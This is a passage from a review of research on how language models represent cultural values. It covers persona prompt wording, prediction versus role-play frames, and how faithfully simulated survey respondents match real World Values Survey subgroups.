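Even in conversations about values, people mentioned helpfulness almost five times as often as agreement with their values. Yao and colleagues also measured how much the preferred and rejected responses differed in the values they expressed. The share mentioning values rose from 5.7 percent in the quarter of pairs with the most similar values to 15.5 percent in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9 and 10.4 percent as the difference grew. If values drove the choice, the share should have kept rising.

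The comments are weak evidence about motives, however. PRISM participants commented on what was good, bad or missing in the whole conversation, not on why they preferred a particular response. Someone may choose an answer that agrees with their values and then comment on its usefulness. The models were also told to use no more than 50 words, which left little room to express values. Participants separately rated how important each attribute was to their choice, which is a more direct measure, but Yao and colleagues did not use those ratings in this analysis.

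Before talking with the models, PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with their values averaged 54, with much more disagreement among participants. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of three datasets used for preference training, found that the most common values were information seeking and wisdom or knowledge. Such data measure what people want from an assistant much better than how a community ranks family, authority or freedom.

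People may even prefer advice that goes against what their values seem to recommend. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in Britain and the United States eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. Suppose a parent who puts family first is considering a promotion. One advisor would also put family first but recommend accepting the promotion, because the extra money will help to care for the children. Another would recommend refusing it, but only to stay free for a better offer. The third would recommend refusing it for the sake of the family.

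In 40 percent of choices, participants picked the advisor that shared only their reasons. That was 10 percentage points more than for the advisor that shared only their decision, and 8 points more than for the one that shared both. Preference for an advisor is therefore not a reliable sign of agreement with its recommendation.

One problem with this interpretation is that Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. In Re3Culture, the same type of questionnaire barely predicted priorities in specific situations. Some participants may therefore have favoured the decision that the study classified as going against their values.

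### When the same answer rests on different values

Asking people directly what should be done avoids some problems with preferences, but their answers may not reveal the values behind them. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a Singaporean and a Chinese participant both said media companies should be accountable for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean listed one value, sharing only accurate and verified information. The Chinese participant ranked public safety and social order first, followed by holding large platforms accountable for the harm they cause.

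A survey would count these answers as agreement. But if they had been asked about an accurate report that could cause panic, the Singaporean's priority would favour publishing it and the Chinese participant's might favour holding it back. A model trained only on the original answers would have no basis for predicting this difference.

Two participants are too few to establish a difference between countries, and people from the same country can differ too. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours should not pressure one another over air-conditioning during a heatwave, but one gave priority to educating people with facts and the other to respecting their freedom. Yao and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations and do not report how common such cases are.

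They solve this by collecting each writer's ranking of the values along with their response. To check that the order of the values matters, they had a language model judge whether each response fitted its writer's ranking. They then swapped the top two values in the ranking and repeated the test on the same responses.

| Judgement | Original ranking | Top two values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Response clearly reflects the order | 34.9% | 12.5% |
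| Response fits the values, but the order is unclear | 60.4% | 72.0% |
| Response conflicts with the ranking | 4.7% | 15.5% |

Swapping the values cut the share of clear matches by almost two-thirds and more than tripled the conflicts, so the order contains information. However, 84.5 percent of responses were still compatible with the wrong order. Most responses therefore do not make their author's top priority clear, which is a reason to ask authors for it and a difficulty for methods such as DOVE that have only the text.

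The low rate of conflict with the original rankings is partly a result of the project's rules, because reviewers were instructed to return any submission in which a lower-ranked value determined the answer.

Yao and colleagues found that the rankings were most similar between people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic. They differed more when the topic changed, even within a culture, so rankings from questions about family are a poor substitute for rankings from questions about law.

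## How the wording of a persona prompt changes the answers

A persona prompt tells the model whose answers to give, and its wording matters a great deal. In the steering test by Khan and colleagues, an optimised prompt cut the models' average distance from human answers by about two-thirds compared with a plain one. Tao and colleagues warn that their country results may depend on the language and phrasing of their prompts. A poor match with a group may therefore reflect the prompt as well as the model.

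### The parts of a persona prompt

Anyone who writes a persona prompt has to settle five things:

- the attributes, such as nationality, age or occupation, and the words that convey them;
- the grammatical person, for example "I am", "you are" or "a person who is";
- the role instruction, which asks the model to answer a user, play a person or predict what a person would say;
- the language of the instruction and of the question;
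- the answer format, such as a number, a listed option or free text.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) examined prompts from 47 papers and found three common ways to assign a role. A direct prompt begins "You are a Hispanic woman", and a third-person prompt begins "Think of a Hispanic woman". An interview prompt is a short script in which the respondent has already stated her gender and ethnicity. The papers also conveyed attributes through a name ("Ms. Hernandez"), an ordinary description, or labelled categories such as "a person of gender 'female'".

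Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five open models, using 100 opinion questions from American surveys. The interview format helped the best model, OLMo-2-7B, only a little. Its average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.12 with an interview and 0.14 with a direct or third-person description, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

The wording had a much larger effect on free text. When the researchers used English prompts to ask OLMo-2-32B for self-descriptions by Hispanic personas, 98.8 percent of the responses were not in English with the third-person description, but all were in English with the interview format.

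Adding attributes to a prompt may also weaken the effect of those already there, such as nationality. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave a 24-item Hofstede questionnaire to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They compared Saudi and American personas of the same age and gender, and measured how much of the published difference between the two countries' Hofstede scores the personas reproduced. In English, prompts that named only the country reproduced 95.7 percent of the difference, and prompts that added gender and age reproduced 84.9 percent. In Arabic, the share fell from 81.4 to 57.3 percent. The size of the drop is uncertain because the country-only figures come from a single pair of personas in each language.

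### Four frames for the same question

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues compared role instructions in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. Suppose the survey question is how important God is in the respondent's life, and the target country is Jordan. The question is in Arabic in all four prompts, and only the opening changes. The table gives the openings in English.

| Frame | Opening | Task |
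|---|---|---|
| Language only | None | Answer the question |
| Personalisation | "I am from Jordan." | Answer a user from Jordan |
| Role-play | "Answer as if you are from Jordan." | Answer as a Jordanian |
| Prediction | "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | Predict a Jordanian's answer |

All the frames should lead to the same answer to a factual question, such as whether a 20-year-old in the United States may drive. It is less clear whether they should for a question about values. A user who mentions being from Jordan has not asked the model to adopt Jordanian opinions, so the model has not necessarily failed if its answer stays the same under personalisation.

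Every prompt ended with the same instruction to choose a listed option and, if unsure, the one closest to "your view". That wording suits role-play prompts better than prediction prompts, which ask the model for someone else's answer.

Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 13 pairs of language and country:

- Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco;
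- English in Great Britain, Kenya and the United States;
- Spanish in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico;
- French in Canada, Hindi in India, Russian in Russia and Chinese in China.

The human reference for each pair was the distribution of answers from people who took the survey in that language in that country between 2017 and 2022. For the language-only frame, the reference included everyone who took the survey in that language, so its target differs slightly from that of the other frames.

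### Directional alignment

A prompt can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to people's. The study therefore measures directional alignment, the reduction in distance to the human distribution:

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R is its answer under one of the four frames, and H is the human distribution. The distance d is the normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation for unordered ones. A positive result means the answer moved closer to the human distribution. The study reports the size of the change, d(R, B), separately as the shift.

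GPT-5.4's answers began at an average distance of 0.343 from the human distributions. Under the prediction frame the distance was 0.270, so directional alignment, the reduction in distance, was 0.073, about a fifth of the original gap. The shift in the answers was 0.261, more than three times that reduction, so much of the movement did not bring them closer to people's answers.

The remaining gap could not have fallen to zero. The 21,008 responses work out to one per question, country, model and frame, and a single answer can't match the distribution of a group whose members disagree. In the earlier four-option example, even the best single answer was 0.27 from the group's distribution. A fifth of the total gap is therefore more than a fifth of the part that better answers could have closed.

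### Results by model and frame

The table shows directional alignment for each frame. Coverage is the share of questions with a usable answer under the prediction frame.

| Model | Language only | Personalisation | Role-play | Prediction | Coverage, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
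| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

Using the local language without naming a country moved three of the four models slightly further from people's answers. Asking the models to predict people's answers worked best for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. It beat role-play in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen.

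Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, because prediction helped it no more than role-play overall and did better in only seven of the 13 pairs. Its answers moved slightly further under prediction (0.209, against 0.192 for role-play) but came no closer to the human distributions. On average, a user's mention of a country helped almost as much as either explicit instruction.

When asked to predict answers, the models improved most on questions about religion and science, by 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini. These questions were also Claude's clearest success. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also improved by more than 0.1 on economic fairness and work. Results on trust in institutions, fair elections and accountability for corruption improved little or got worse. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted far too much institutional trust in India and missed the high level reported in China. The models may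 reproduce the best-known contrasts between countries, such as how religious they are, but not how people regard their courts or elections.

Results by country followed a similar pattern. Jordan had the largest gain for three of the models. For GPT-5.4, the gain was only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's predictions for both countries were worse than its default answers. A prompt can easily overshoot when the country differs little from the model's default, as with Switzerland in the study by Tao and colleagues.

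Switching the frame from role-play to prediction can reverse the ranking of two models. In Russian, the local model YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B scored 0.020 under role-play, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.012. Under prediction, GPT-5.4 scored 0.081, well ahead of YandexGPT at 0.010. Local models had no general advantage. Under prediction, the Arabic model Jais moved away from the human answers in the three Arab countries, while all four of the larger models moved closer.

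### What refusals do to the comparison

Gemini's score for prediction is the highest in the table, but that score leaves out 21 percent of the questions. Gemini answered more questions under role-play (86.1 percent), so the two averages cover different sets of questions.

As a rough check, counting every missing answer as no improvement lowers Gemini's score to about 0.059 for prediction and 0.051 for role-play, which halves the difference between them. GPT-5.4's score barely changes, at 0.071, and is now the highest. The missing answers could have either raised or lowered Gemini's original score, since many of its refusals were in Arabic, where its average gain was high (0.121). Prediction still scores higher than role-play, but the evidence for this is much stronger from GPT-5.4 than from Gemini.

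### Why prediction and role-play may be different tasks

A prediction about survey respondents can be right or wrong, but role-play has no single correct answer, because a Jordanian who considers religion unimportant is still a Jordanian. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that personalisation and role-play produce a language model's answer influenced by a country, whereas the third-person question produces an explicit forecast. A model might be able to predict what most Jordanians say and still give its usual answers when it responds in the first person.

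Scoring a single answer may also favour prediction. Suppose 70 percent of a group choose option A and 30 percent choose option B. A model that predicts the most likely answer always picks A, which has a total variation distance of 0.30 from the group's distribution. A model that plays a different member each time picks A in 70 percent of runs and B in 30 percent. Over many runs its answers match the group's distribution, but its single answers are on average farther from it, at (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42. If role-play produced more varied answers in the experiment, part of prediction's advantage comes from the scoring. Repeating each prompt many times and comparing the full distributions would test this.

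Asseri and Asseri avoided the problem by using JEV's probabilities for all the options. They compared an instruction to imagine being the person with a description of a respondent followed by the question "Which answer would they choose?" Coverage of the Saudi–American difference measures how far the answers moved in the expected direction. Total error also counts movement in other directions. It is 0 percent for a perfect match and 100 percent if the two sets of personas answer identically.

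| Language and frame | Difference covered | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| English, role-play | 103.5% | 68.2% |
| English, prediction | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Arabic, role-play | 70.2% | 74.1% |
| Arabic, prediction | 42.1% | 71.2% |

Prediction prompts changed JEV's answers less than role-play prompts did, whereas the four chat models showed the opposite pattern. Prediction still gave a lower total error in both languages, though only slightly in Arabic. Role-play in English exaggerated some contrasts. For example, Saudi personas scored 60.6 points below American ones on indulgence, while the published difference is 16 points. The published scores come from samples that differ in period and composition, so these figures measure agreement with a benchmark, not with Saudis and Americans today.

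A study that tests only role-play, or only estimates of a country's answers, can't assume that its result holds for the other task. A model that gives accurate national estimates, like those Daryani and colleagues collected, may still role-play a person from that country poorly, so poor role-play does not show that a model lacks knowledge of the country. Studies are also hard to compare for this reason, because Tao and colleagues asked models to answer as a person from a country, while Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from the country would answer.

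### Naming the culture or using its language

Researchers can try to evoke a culture by naming it, writing in its language, or both. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) compares these options using ten models, 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the WVS, and 11 countries, each paired with one language. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

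For each WVS question and each Hofstede dimension, the researchers correlated the models' average scores for the countries with the human averages. A high correlation means that a model's answers rise and fall from country to country as people's do. The 2025 preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), gives these averages:

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |
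| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The models' answers matched a culture's values best when the prompt named the culture in English, and switching to the local language made the match worse. Changing only the language affected the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the changes had little to do with differences between the populations. Even with the culture named, the models' answers remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

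The preprint also shows why a prompt should specify some human perspective. Without one, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not important at all, with the explanation that an AI does not need leisure time. Naming a culture could produce caricature. Gemini's answer as a Dutch persona described a dream of leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama's answers as a Russian persona sometimes began with "Comrade".

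*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) also supports naming the culture in the prompt. Instructions naming a country moved seven of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closer to that country's values, although the models had trouble with Japan and China.

The language of the question and the language of the persona instruction can have separate effects. When Asseri and Asseri mixed English and Arabic, Arabic questions reduced the coverage of the Saudi–American difference by 29.5 percentage points on average, while an Arabic instruction reduced it by 3.9 points. For example, Saudi personas agreed more strongly than American ones that employees should never break an organisation's rules, but only when the statement was in English. The experiment used one official Arabic translation, so the effect of Arabic questions could come from its wording rather than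 from Arabic in general.

### Anthropological and occupational prompts

Some researchers have tried to improve role-play by telling the model how to think about the person. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) built personas from WVS respondents in Egypt and the United States. Each persona specified region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. In their "anthropological prompting", they asked the model to consider, before answering, insiders' and outsiders' views of the culture, the person's background and experience, and the time and place.

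GPT-3.5 answered 30 questions in English with an ordinary prompt and with an anthropological one, and each answer was compared with that of the matching Egyptian respondent. Exact matches rose from 24.4 percent with the ordinary prompt to 28.4 percent with the anthropological one. A softer score, which gives partial credit for nearby options, rose from 48.3 to 51.0 percent. The ordinary prompt allowed only an answer number, while the anthropological one let the model reason first. The gain may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the anthropological content of the prompt.

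Simply asking the questions in Arabic produced a similar gain for GPT-3.5, from 47.1 to 50.2 percent on the softer score. For LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained mostly on English data, asking in Arabic lowered the score from 48.0 to 44.7 percent. These models are old, but the difference suggests that the benefit of a local language depends on the model's training.

Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used persona prompts that named an occupation instead of a country. They asked five open models to answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map as, for example, an average human being working as an accountant. They compiled the list of 234 occupations with help from ChatGPT.

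Personas in accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved the answers towards secular values, while pastors and other religious leaders moved them towards traditional ones. But the answers for most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side of the map, near Protestant Europe and other Western regions.

Eren and colleagues had no survey answers from real accountants or pastors, so their results show what the models associate with each job but not whether those associations are accurate. The results also suggest that naming an occupation does little to change a model's default cultural values, so a prompt for "a nurse" that omits the country may produce answers that reflect broadly Western values.

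## How faithfully personas reproduce real subgroups

Researchers can check personas defined by age, education, religion or ethnicity against the World Values Survey (WVS) answers of real group members. How faithful the personas appear depends on which property of the group the researchers compare.

### Four levels of fidelity

A simulation can be faithful to a subgroup at four levels:

- the modal answer to each question;
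- the response distribution for each question;
- the correlations between answers, if views that go together among real members also go together in the simulation;
- the differences between groups, if the simulated groups differ from one another in the same direction and by the same amount as the real ones.

Matching the distributions does not guarantee matching the correlations. Suppose that 60 of 100 older respondents say God is very important in their lives, and 60 say divorce is wrong. A simulation produces the same totals, but the answers combine differently:

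| Views held | Real group | Simulated group |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 36 |
| Only that God is very important | 5 | 24 |
| Only that divorce is wrong | 5 | 24 |
| Neither | 35 | 16 |

On each question, the simulation has the right modal answer and a total variation distance of zero from the real group. However, the two views have a correlation of 0.79 among the real respondents and zero in the simulation. The simulation would therefore put the share of people who hold both views at 36 percent instead of 55 percent.

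A simulation will make this error if the prompt describes only the group and the model answers each question in a separate conversation, because nothing then links the answers. Personas with more attributes may restore part of the link. For example, if some personas are religious and others are not, the religious ones should tend to hold both views.

Small errors in the simulated distributions can also erase most of the difference between groups. Suppose 70 percent of older people and 50 percent of younger people agree with a statement, but the simulated shares are 62 and 58 percent. Each share is off by only 8 points, but the gap between the groups, which the subgroup personas were supposed to capture, has shrunk from 20 points to 4.

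### Personas compared with no persona

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether detailed personas help models reproduce real people's survey answers. They used WVS records of American respondents and two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. For each respondent, the models answered 31 questions twice, once without a persona and once with a persona of up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The researchers compared each answer with the respondent's own. Their softer score gives partial credit for options close to the respondent's answer.

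| Condition | Exact matches | Softer score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama, no persona | 37.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama, persona | 36.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen, no persona | 39.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen, persona | 39.8% | 62.7% |

None of the overall differences between results with and without a persona is statistically significant. The paper's abstract states that personas significantly degrade performance in many cases, but these totals don't support a claim that strong.

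Although the totals were stable, matches rose for some groups and fell for others. With personas, Llama's exact matches rose from 34.7 to 36.6 percent for people on low incomes and fell from 37.9 to 36.7 percent for those on medium incomes. Qwen's rose from 33.7 to 36.1 percent for the least educated but fell from 39.1 to 37.4 percent for unskilled workers. The largest changes tended to occur in the smallest groups. Qwen's matches rose by almost six percentage points for farm owners, of whom there were only four. Since each persona answered each question once, chance probably explains many of these changes.

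Scoring answers against individuals also favours a model that always gives the most common answer, as in the comparison of prediction with role-play. Personas could therefore make the distribution of answers more realistic and still lower the score. Models also often match US opinions fairly well by default, which leaves less for a persona to improve. The test does show that adding attributes does not always improve the match.

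### Compressed diversity

Simulated people also tend to resemble one another too closely. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) built personas from 80 WVS respondents in each of 14 countries and had six open models answer 31 questions as these personas. Their diversity score is the average difference between the answers of two personas from different countries, on a scale from 0 (always identical) to 100.

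| Respondents | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| People | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 31.2 |
| Mistral | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen-3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 17.5 |

Even the most varied model scores lower than humans, and Gemma-2's score is less than half the human score. Fine-tuning the models on survey answers reduced every score to below 11.

The diversity score combines differences between countries with disagreement within them. If two countries were each split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a random person from one would disagree with a random person from the other half the time, so the score would be 50 even though the countries did not differ. A low score shows that the personas are too alike, but not which kind of variation the model has lost.

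For Re3Culture, Yao and colleagues looked within countries, comparing their human participants with simulations by nine general-purpose models (including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro), five models developed for particular Asian languages or regions, and 22 versions of a Qwen model trained on cultural data. They gave the models the same Schwartz questionnaire as the participants, using three kinds of prompt: one that named no culture, one that asked for values widely shared in the culture, and one that gave a participant's demographic profile.

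Naming the culture or giving a demographic profile brought the simulated answers closer to the participants', but random subsets of the participants were still much closer to the full sample. The simulated answers also varied less across demographic profiles than the human subgroups' answers did.

In nearly all the cultures, the simulated values were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they personally valued, even though the demographic prompt asked for the respondent's personal perspective.

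The simulations fitted adults aged 18 to 44 better than those aged 45 and over. In Singapore, they fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones, such as Eurasians. A persona prompt that names only the culture therefore doesn't represent all members of that culture equally well.

Sampling noise could account for part of these patterns. Small human subgroups differ from one another partly by chance, whereas the profile-based simulations used a low temperature of 0.2, which suppresses random variation. Some difference in spread would appear even if the simulations matched each group's true average. A small group's measured values are also likely to be farther from any prediction, which could affect the results for Eurasians and perhaps for older adults. Splitting each human subgroup at random and comparing the halves would show how much of the difference is noise.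 Noise doesn't readily explain the closer match to perceived values, because the same people reported both sets of values.

Describing the culture or the person in the prompt improved the commercial models' match on both Hofstede's and Schwartz's questionnaires, but it did not consistently help on the open-ended questions.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) offer an explanation for both the compressed diversity and the reliance on a group's public image, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They argue that training rewards likely text, so models tend towards a group's typical answer and understate the variation among its members. They also point out that online text rarely states who wrote it, so when a prompt names a group, the model may draw on what outsiders write about its members as well as what the members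 write. They found evidence of both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities.

Their distinction between insiders and outsiders differs from the one between personal and perceived values, because the people who described their community in Re3Culture belonged to it. But both studies suggest that models reproduce how a group appears more readily than what its members privately think.

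### How answers go together

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether simulations preserve relationships between answers. They used 193 WVS questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. The 21 models they compared are all versions of one small model, Phi-3-mini. Ten used persona prompts, ten used an existing set of adapters called OpinionGPT, and one had no steering. Each adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour, had been trained on Reddit posts from forums for its group, such as r/AskAGerman.

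Every version answered each question 500 times. OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompts to the human response distributions for eight of the ten groups. The unsteered model's answers already varied too little, and persona prompts reduced the variation further, sometimes producing the same answer every time. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's did.

The researchers calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered or numerical options, then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. For example, if groups that value religion more also tend to respect authority more, those two questions have a positive correlation. This produced one table of correlations for people and one for each steering method. The researchers then measured how similar each method's table was to the human one, with 1 meaning an identical pattern and 0 no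 relationship. They repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics.

| Compared with the human pattern | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human answers, shuffled to remove the pattern | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two random halves of the human data, compared with each other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Persona prompts and OpinionGPT both missed most of the pattern of correlations between people's answers to different questions. OpinionGPT did better on individual questions but reproduced this pattern even less well than persona prompts did. Its correlations were slightly closer to the human ones in size, though, with a typical error of 0.64 compared with 0.68 for persona prompts.

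These correlations are between group averages, so they show whether differences between groups go together across questions, but not whether the same individuals who value God also oppose divorce. Williams and colleagues drew each answer independently, so they had no simulated individuals whose answers they could compare. As an alternative, they suggest giving the model its earlier answers before each new question, which would create such individuals.

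With only ten groups, an error in one or two averages can also change a correlation considerably. A larger model might produce fewer such errors. Still, the mismatch agrees with Libovický's earlier finding on correlations. A good match on individual questions is therefore weak evidence that a simulation can support research on how beliefs are connected.

### Too little consensus and too much

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, examines how strongly the members of a group agree on a shared set of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to WVS answers from ten countries on 12 topics. The method has three steps:

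1. Correlate the answers of every pair of respondents.
2. Find the single factor that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. Each respondent's weight on the factor indicates how close that person is to the consensus.
3. Average the respondents' answers using these weights. The result is the consensus answer to each question.

The strength of the consensus is the share of variation that the first factor explains:

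VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

Here N is the number of respondents. Each λ is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix and measures how much variation one factor explains. If everyone's answers rose and fell together, VE would be 1.

The simulated respondents for each country were ten models, each with six prompts that named the country. The researchers calculated how often the models' consensus answer, rounded to the nearest option, matched the human one. They also subtracted the human VE from the models' VE, so a positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than people did. The table gives averages for five less ethnically diverse countries (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five more diverse ones (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States).

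| Topic | Same answer, less diverse | VE difference, less diverse | Same answer, more diverse | VE difference, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.121 | 80% | +0.228 |
| Religious values | 80% | +0.176 | 100% | +0.167 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.150 | 36% | +0.202 |
| Ethical values | 50% | −0.216 | 34% | −0.101 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.305 | 44% | −0.031 |

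On corruption and religion, the models' consensus answers mostly matched people's, but the models agreed on them too strongly. On science and technology, the models also agreed too strongly, and their consensus answers usually differed from people's. On happiness in the less diverse countries, the models agreed much less than people did. Overall, the models' agreement was too strong in 18 of the 24 combinations of 12 topics and two country groups.

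The prompts named only a country, so the results do not show how well the models represent its subgroups. The 60 simulated respondents came from ten models, five of them from the Qwen family, all run at a temperature of zero. Their disagreement therefore reflects differences between models and prompts, not the range of answers that one model would give for a varied population. The results do show that combining several models does not reliably reproduce human disagreement.

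Both measures have weaknesses. Most WVS questions about science and technology use ten-point scales, on which two rounded averages are less likely to match than on a yes-or-no question. This makes the models' answers on that topic look worse relative to their answers on religion. By chance alone, the first factor tends to explain more of the variation in a sample of 60 than in a much larger one, so the smaller positive differences in VE may mean little.

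### Giving personas more human data

If a few demographic attributes produce simulated people who are too alike, more detailed personas might help. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, build profiles from combinations of values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* describes personas based on individuals' survey answers. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, derive personas from surveys, film reviews or shopping histories. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards realistic evaluation of cultural value alignment in large language models*, try to make the simulation itself more varied.

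| Method | Human data it uses |
|---|---|
| Culturally grounded profiles | Variables taken from the WVS, but no individual's answers; response distributions of real groups for testing |
| Diversity enhancement | Survey answers from each country for comparison |
| Calibrated value personas | Individuals' answers to the cultural map questions in the target country, and response distributions on other questions for calibration |
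| Data-derived personas | Records of individuals' behaviour or survey answers; for reliable gains, 40 percent or more of the target survey's questions plus the respondents' true demographics |

Greco and colleagues began with ten variables, including religiosity, trust, national pride and views on gender equality, and had a model write a profile for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. A model then answered 36 WVS questions as each persona. The researchers grouped the answers by continent, education and urban or rural residence, and compared them with human distributions for 45 groups. The alignment score, which is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance, was 0.79 overall and ranged from 0.63 to 0.84.

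A score of 0.79 may not indicate high fidelity, because a model that answers at random might also score high. For example, if a group's answers split 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent across four options, a model that chose each option equally often would score 0.83 on a normalised scale. The main evaluation doesn't compare the profiles with an ordinary persona prompt, so it does not show that they improve fidelity. The profiles also include every combination of values once, however rare it is in reality. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that this shows which combinations are possible, not how probable they are. They suggest weighting the profiles to match real populations, which would require data on how often the values occur together.

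Liu and colleagues varied the prompt and the model's configuration, and added a simulated memory, to simulate a group of respondents instead of a single one. They compared the results with human answers to 613 survey questions from the United States and 540 from China. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, their framework brought the model's distribution of answers closer to the human one. Across eleven models, the researchers still found a limited match with both countries and biases related to gender and age. A simulation can have a realistic spread of answers and still be wrong about which people disagree.

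Value personas are written descriptions of real people, based on their answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model answers other WVS questions as each person, and the average over many such personas is the prediction for the country. In tests with 12 models and ten countries, these descriptions usually predicted average opinion better than a country name or a demographic persona did. The largest improvements were for countries such as Ghana that the models otherwise represented poorly. Descriptions also worked better than listing the person's answers as examples.

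The predicted distributions were still too narrow. Raising the temperature widens a distribution, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore add a correction that keeps the average fixed:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's number, and q_k is the corrected probability. T controls the spread, and β is set so that the average doesn't change. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 2, 8, 80 and 10 percent:

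| Distribution | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 8% | 80% | 10% | 2.98 |
| T = 3, no correction | 13% | 21% | 44% | 22% | 2.76 |
| T = 3, with correction | 8% | 16% | 46% | 30% | 2.98 |

The researchers chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. However, the correction adjusts each question separately, so it can widen each distribution without reproducing the correlations between people's answers. It also doesn't correct any error in the average. The tests compared whole countries, so they don't establish how well the method works for subgroups.

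Lee, Perelli and colleagues tested American subgroups, each defined by only one attribute, such as an age range or a political party. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the records of individuals, wrote a persona for each and inferred the person's demographics. For each group, the researchers then used 30 matching personas to estimate the distribution of answers and averaged the estimates.

Personas built from unrelated data rarely beat a prompt with a single attribute, such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the simple prompt had an average total variation distance of 0.151 from the human answers. Personas from shopping histories scored 0.163 and those from film reviews 0.169. The personas did worse partly because the model often inferred the wrong demographics and put them in the wrong groups. For personas based on another opinion survey, assigning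 groups by people's true demographics reduced the distance from 0.184 to 0.159, which was still no better than the simple prompt.

Better results came from personas based on the target survey itself. With true demographics and at least 40 percent of the survey's questions, they beat the simple prompt on the remaining questions. The researchers repeated the test with 80 percent of the questions, using three different splits:

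| Split | Single-attribute prompt | Personas from the same survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The distance fell by 5 to 15 percent, and the advantage was largest for small groups. These gains are modest for personas that draw on so much of the survey. The method could help predict answers to questions a survey left out, but it needs people who have already answered many of the others, so it is of little help with a subgroup that nobody has surveyed.

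## Training a model on subgroup survey answers

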